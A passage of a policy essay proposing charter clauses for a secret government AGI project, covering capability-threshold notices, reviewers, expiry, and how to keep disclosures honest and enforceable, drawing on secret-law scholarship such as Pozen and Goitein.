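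5. *Permitted secrets.* The project may hide its weights, training methods, security arrangements and dangerous technical results. To hide anything else, it must show a substantial probability of serious harm. (Manes proposed this standard for secret law.)
6. *Capability thresholds.* The project will test its models each time computing power grows by a set amount. If a model crosses a published threshold, the project will tell its overseers within a week and the public within three months. (Hastings-Woodhouse proposed similar triggers for reports to the project's own leaders.)
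7. *Reviewers.* Legislators from both parties and their cleared staff may see everything. Employees may object anonymously through a representative, and the minority party will appoint an ombudsman. (These ideas come from Pozen, Hastings-Woodhouse and Katyal respectively.)
8. *Expiry.* The charter and all the secret rules under it lapse after four years unless Congress and the officials then in office renew them. (This adapts Rudesill's expiry rule.)

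Under the fourth clause, the project could secretly forbid a drone from firing near a hospital, because this restricts what the drone may do, but it could not secretly permit the drone to follow illegal orders.

A notice under the sixth clause might say that a model had crossed the threshold for attacking computer networks, that the overseers had the results, and that the project would not train a larger model for 60 days. A voter who read it would know what had changed and whom to ask, though not which networks the model could break into.

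### Would the notices reveal too much?

A rival might find that notice useful, because it would confirm that the method worked and reveal roughly when. Defenders of secret law make a related argument, described in Just Security, that law and secret facts are sometimes too closely connected for officials to publish one without the other.

Experience with surveillance suggests that officials can often separate what can be published from what must stay classified if they know in advance that they will have to. Goitein reports that after Edward Snowden's disclosures, the surveillance court's judges wrote opinions on bulk collection with publication in mind. Releasing the older opinions took longer because the judges who wrote them had expected them to stay secret. An AGI project could likewise prepare its test reports with a public page and a classified part.

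The charter can also reduce what a rival learns by setting when the project publishes its notices. If they came out every three months, they would not reveal the day a model crossed a threshold. The overseers would hear within a week and could object before the public was told. Some risk would remain, and in a close race even a vague notice might encourage a rival. But if the only danger is that a rival will learn of an impressive ability, it has to be weighed against the interests of the people who may have to live with that ability.

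### Would they become empty formulas?

An agency could satisfy Rudesill's model by using the same few words every time, such as "Subject: Surveillance." The public would learn little from them and might stop reading. The 2015 law on surveillance court opinions has a similar weakness. It lets the executive decide which opinions are significant, and Goitein observes that officials could in theory black out every sentence but one and claim to have complied.

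A summary can also mislead. In March 2010 a federal judge issued an opinion on a Guantánamo detainee, and the court removed it from the public record the next day. The version released in April omitted more than eight pages without noting the omission. It also placed the man's capture "in the general vicinity of Tora Bora", where American troops had fought Al Qaeda. The original had placed it in Parachinar, twelve miles away across mountains that take two or three days to cross. According to Goitein, the change made the government's evidence look better than it was, and outsiders could tell only because a news organization had kept the first version.

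More detailed notices would help a little. The charter could require each one to state what the new ability might do to people, which rule allows the secrecy and what has changed since the last notice. But the Guantánamo case suggests that it is more important to have a reader who has seen both versions. The ombudsman could compare each notice with the classified file and announce if the notice was misleading, without revealing why. Sagar's objection that overseers also work in secret would still apply, but the announcement would at least warn people not to rely on the notice.

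### Could the executive simply ignore them?

An official who intends to hide a programme may also decide not to report it, and the people entitled to the report won't know it is missing. He might not even think he was breaking the law. Dawn Johnsen and Trevor Morrison proposed that the attorney general tell Congress whenever he reads a statute narrowly to avoid a conflict with the Constitution. Pozen points out that the attorney general could secretly read the reporting requirement just as narrowly to excuse himself from reporting.

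Pozen answers that the duty still changes the official's position, because it makes illegal a secret that no rule would otherwise forbid. If anyone finds out, Congress, the courts and voters have a stronger case for punishing her. Her colleagues also have a clearer reason to refuse to help. The threat of punishment is weaker if she expects never to be caught, and Pozen admits that outsiders can do little about officials who are determined to keep a deep secret whatever the consequences. He therefore puts some hope in a bureaucratic culture in which officials look down on such secrets, although he knows of no obvious way to create one.

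Congress can make the duty harder to disobey by making funding conditional on it. Under the U.S. Code, no agency may spend funds on a covert action until the president has issued the required finding. The charter could similarly forbid payments for a training run until the overseers confirm that the notices are complete. The project would need chips, electricity and contractors, so evading the duty would require the people who paid its bills to break the law too. This would be a stronger obstacle to building a new data centre than to signing a classified contract with a laboratory that already owned its computers.

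The charter could also add the duty to the rules the models follow. A model that did much of the project's research could refuse to help train its successor unless the overseers had signed off. But whoever controlled the training could remove the rule, so the overseers would have to test the models as well as read the project's published rules.
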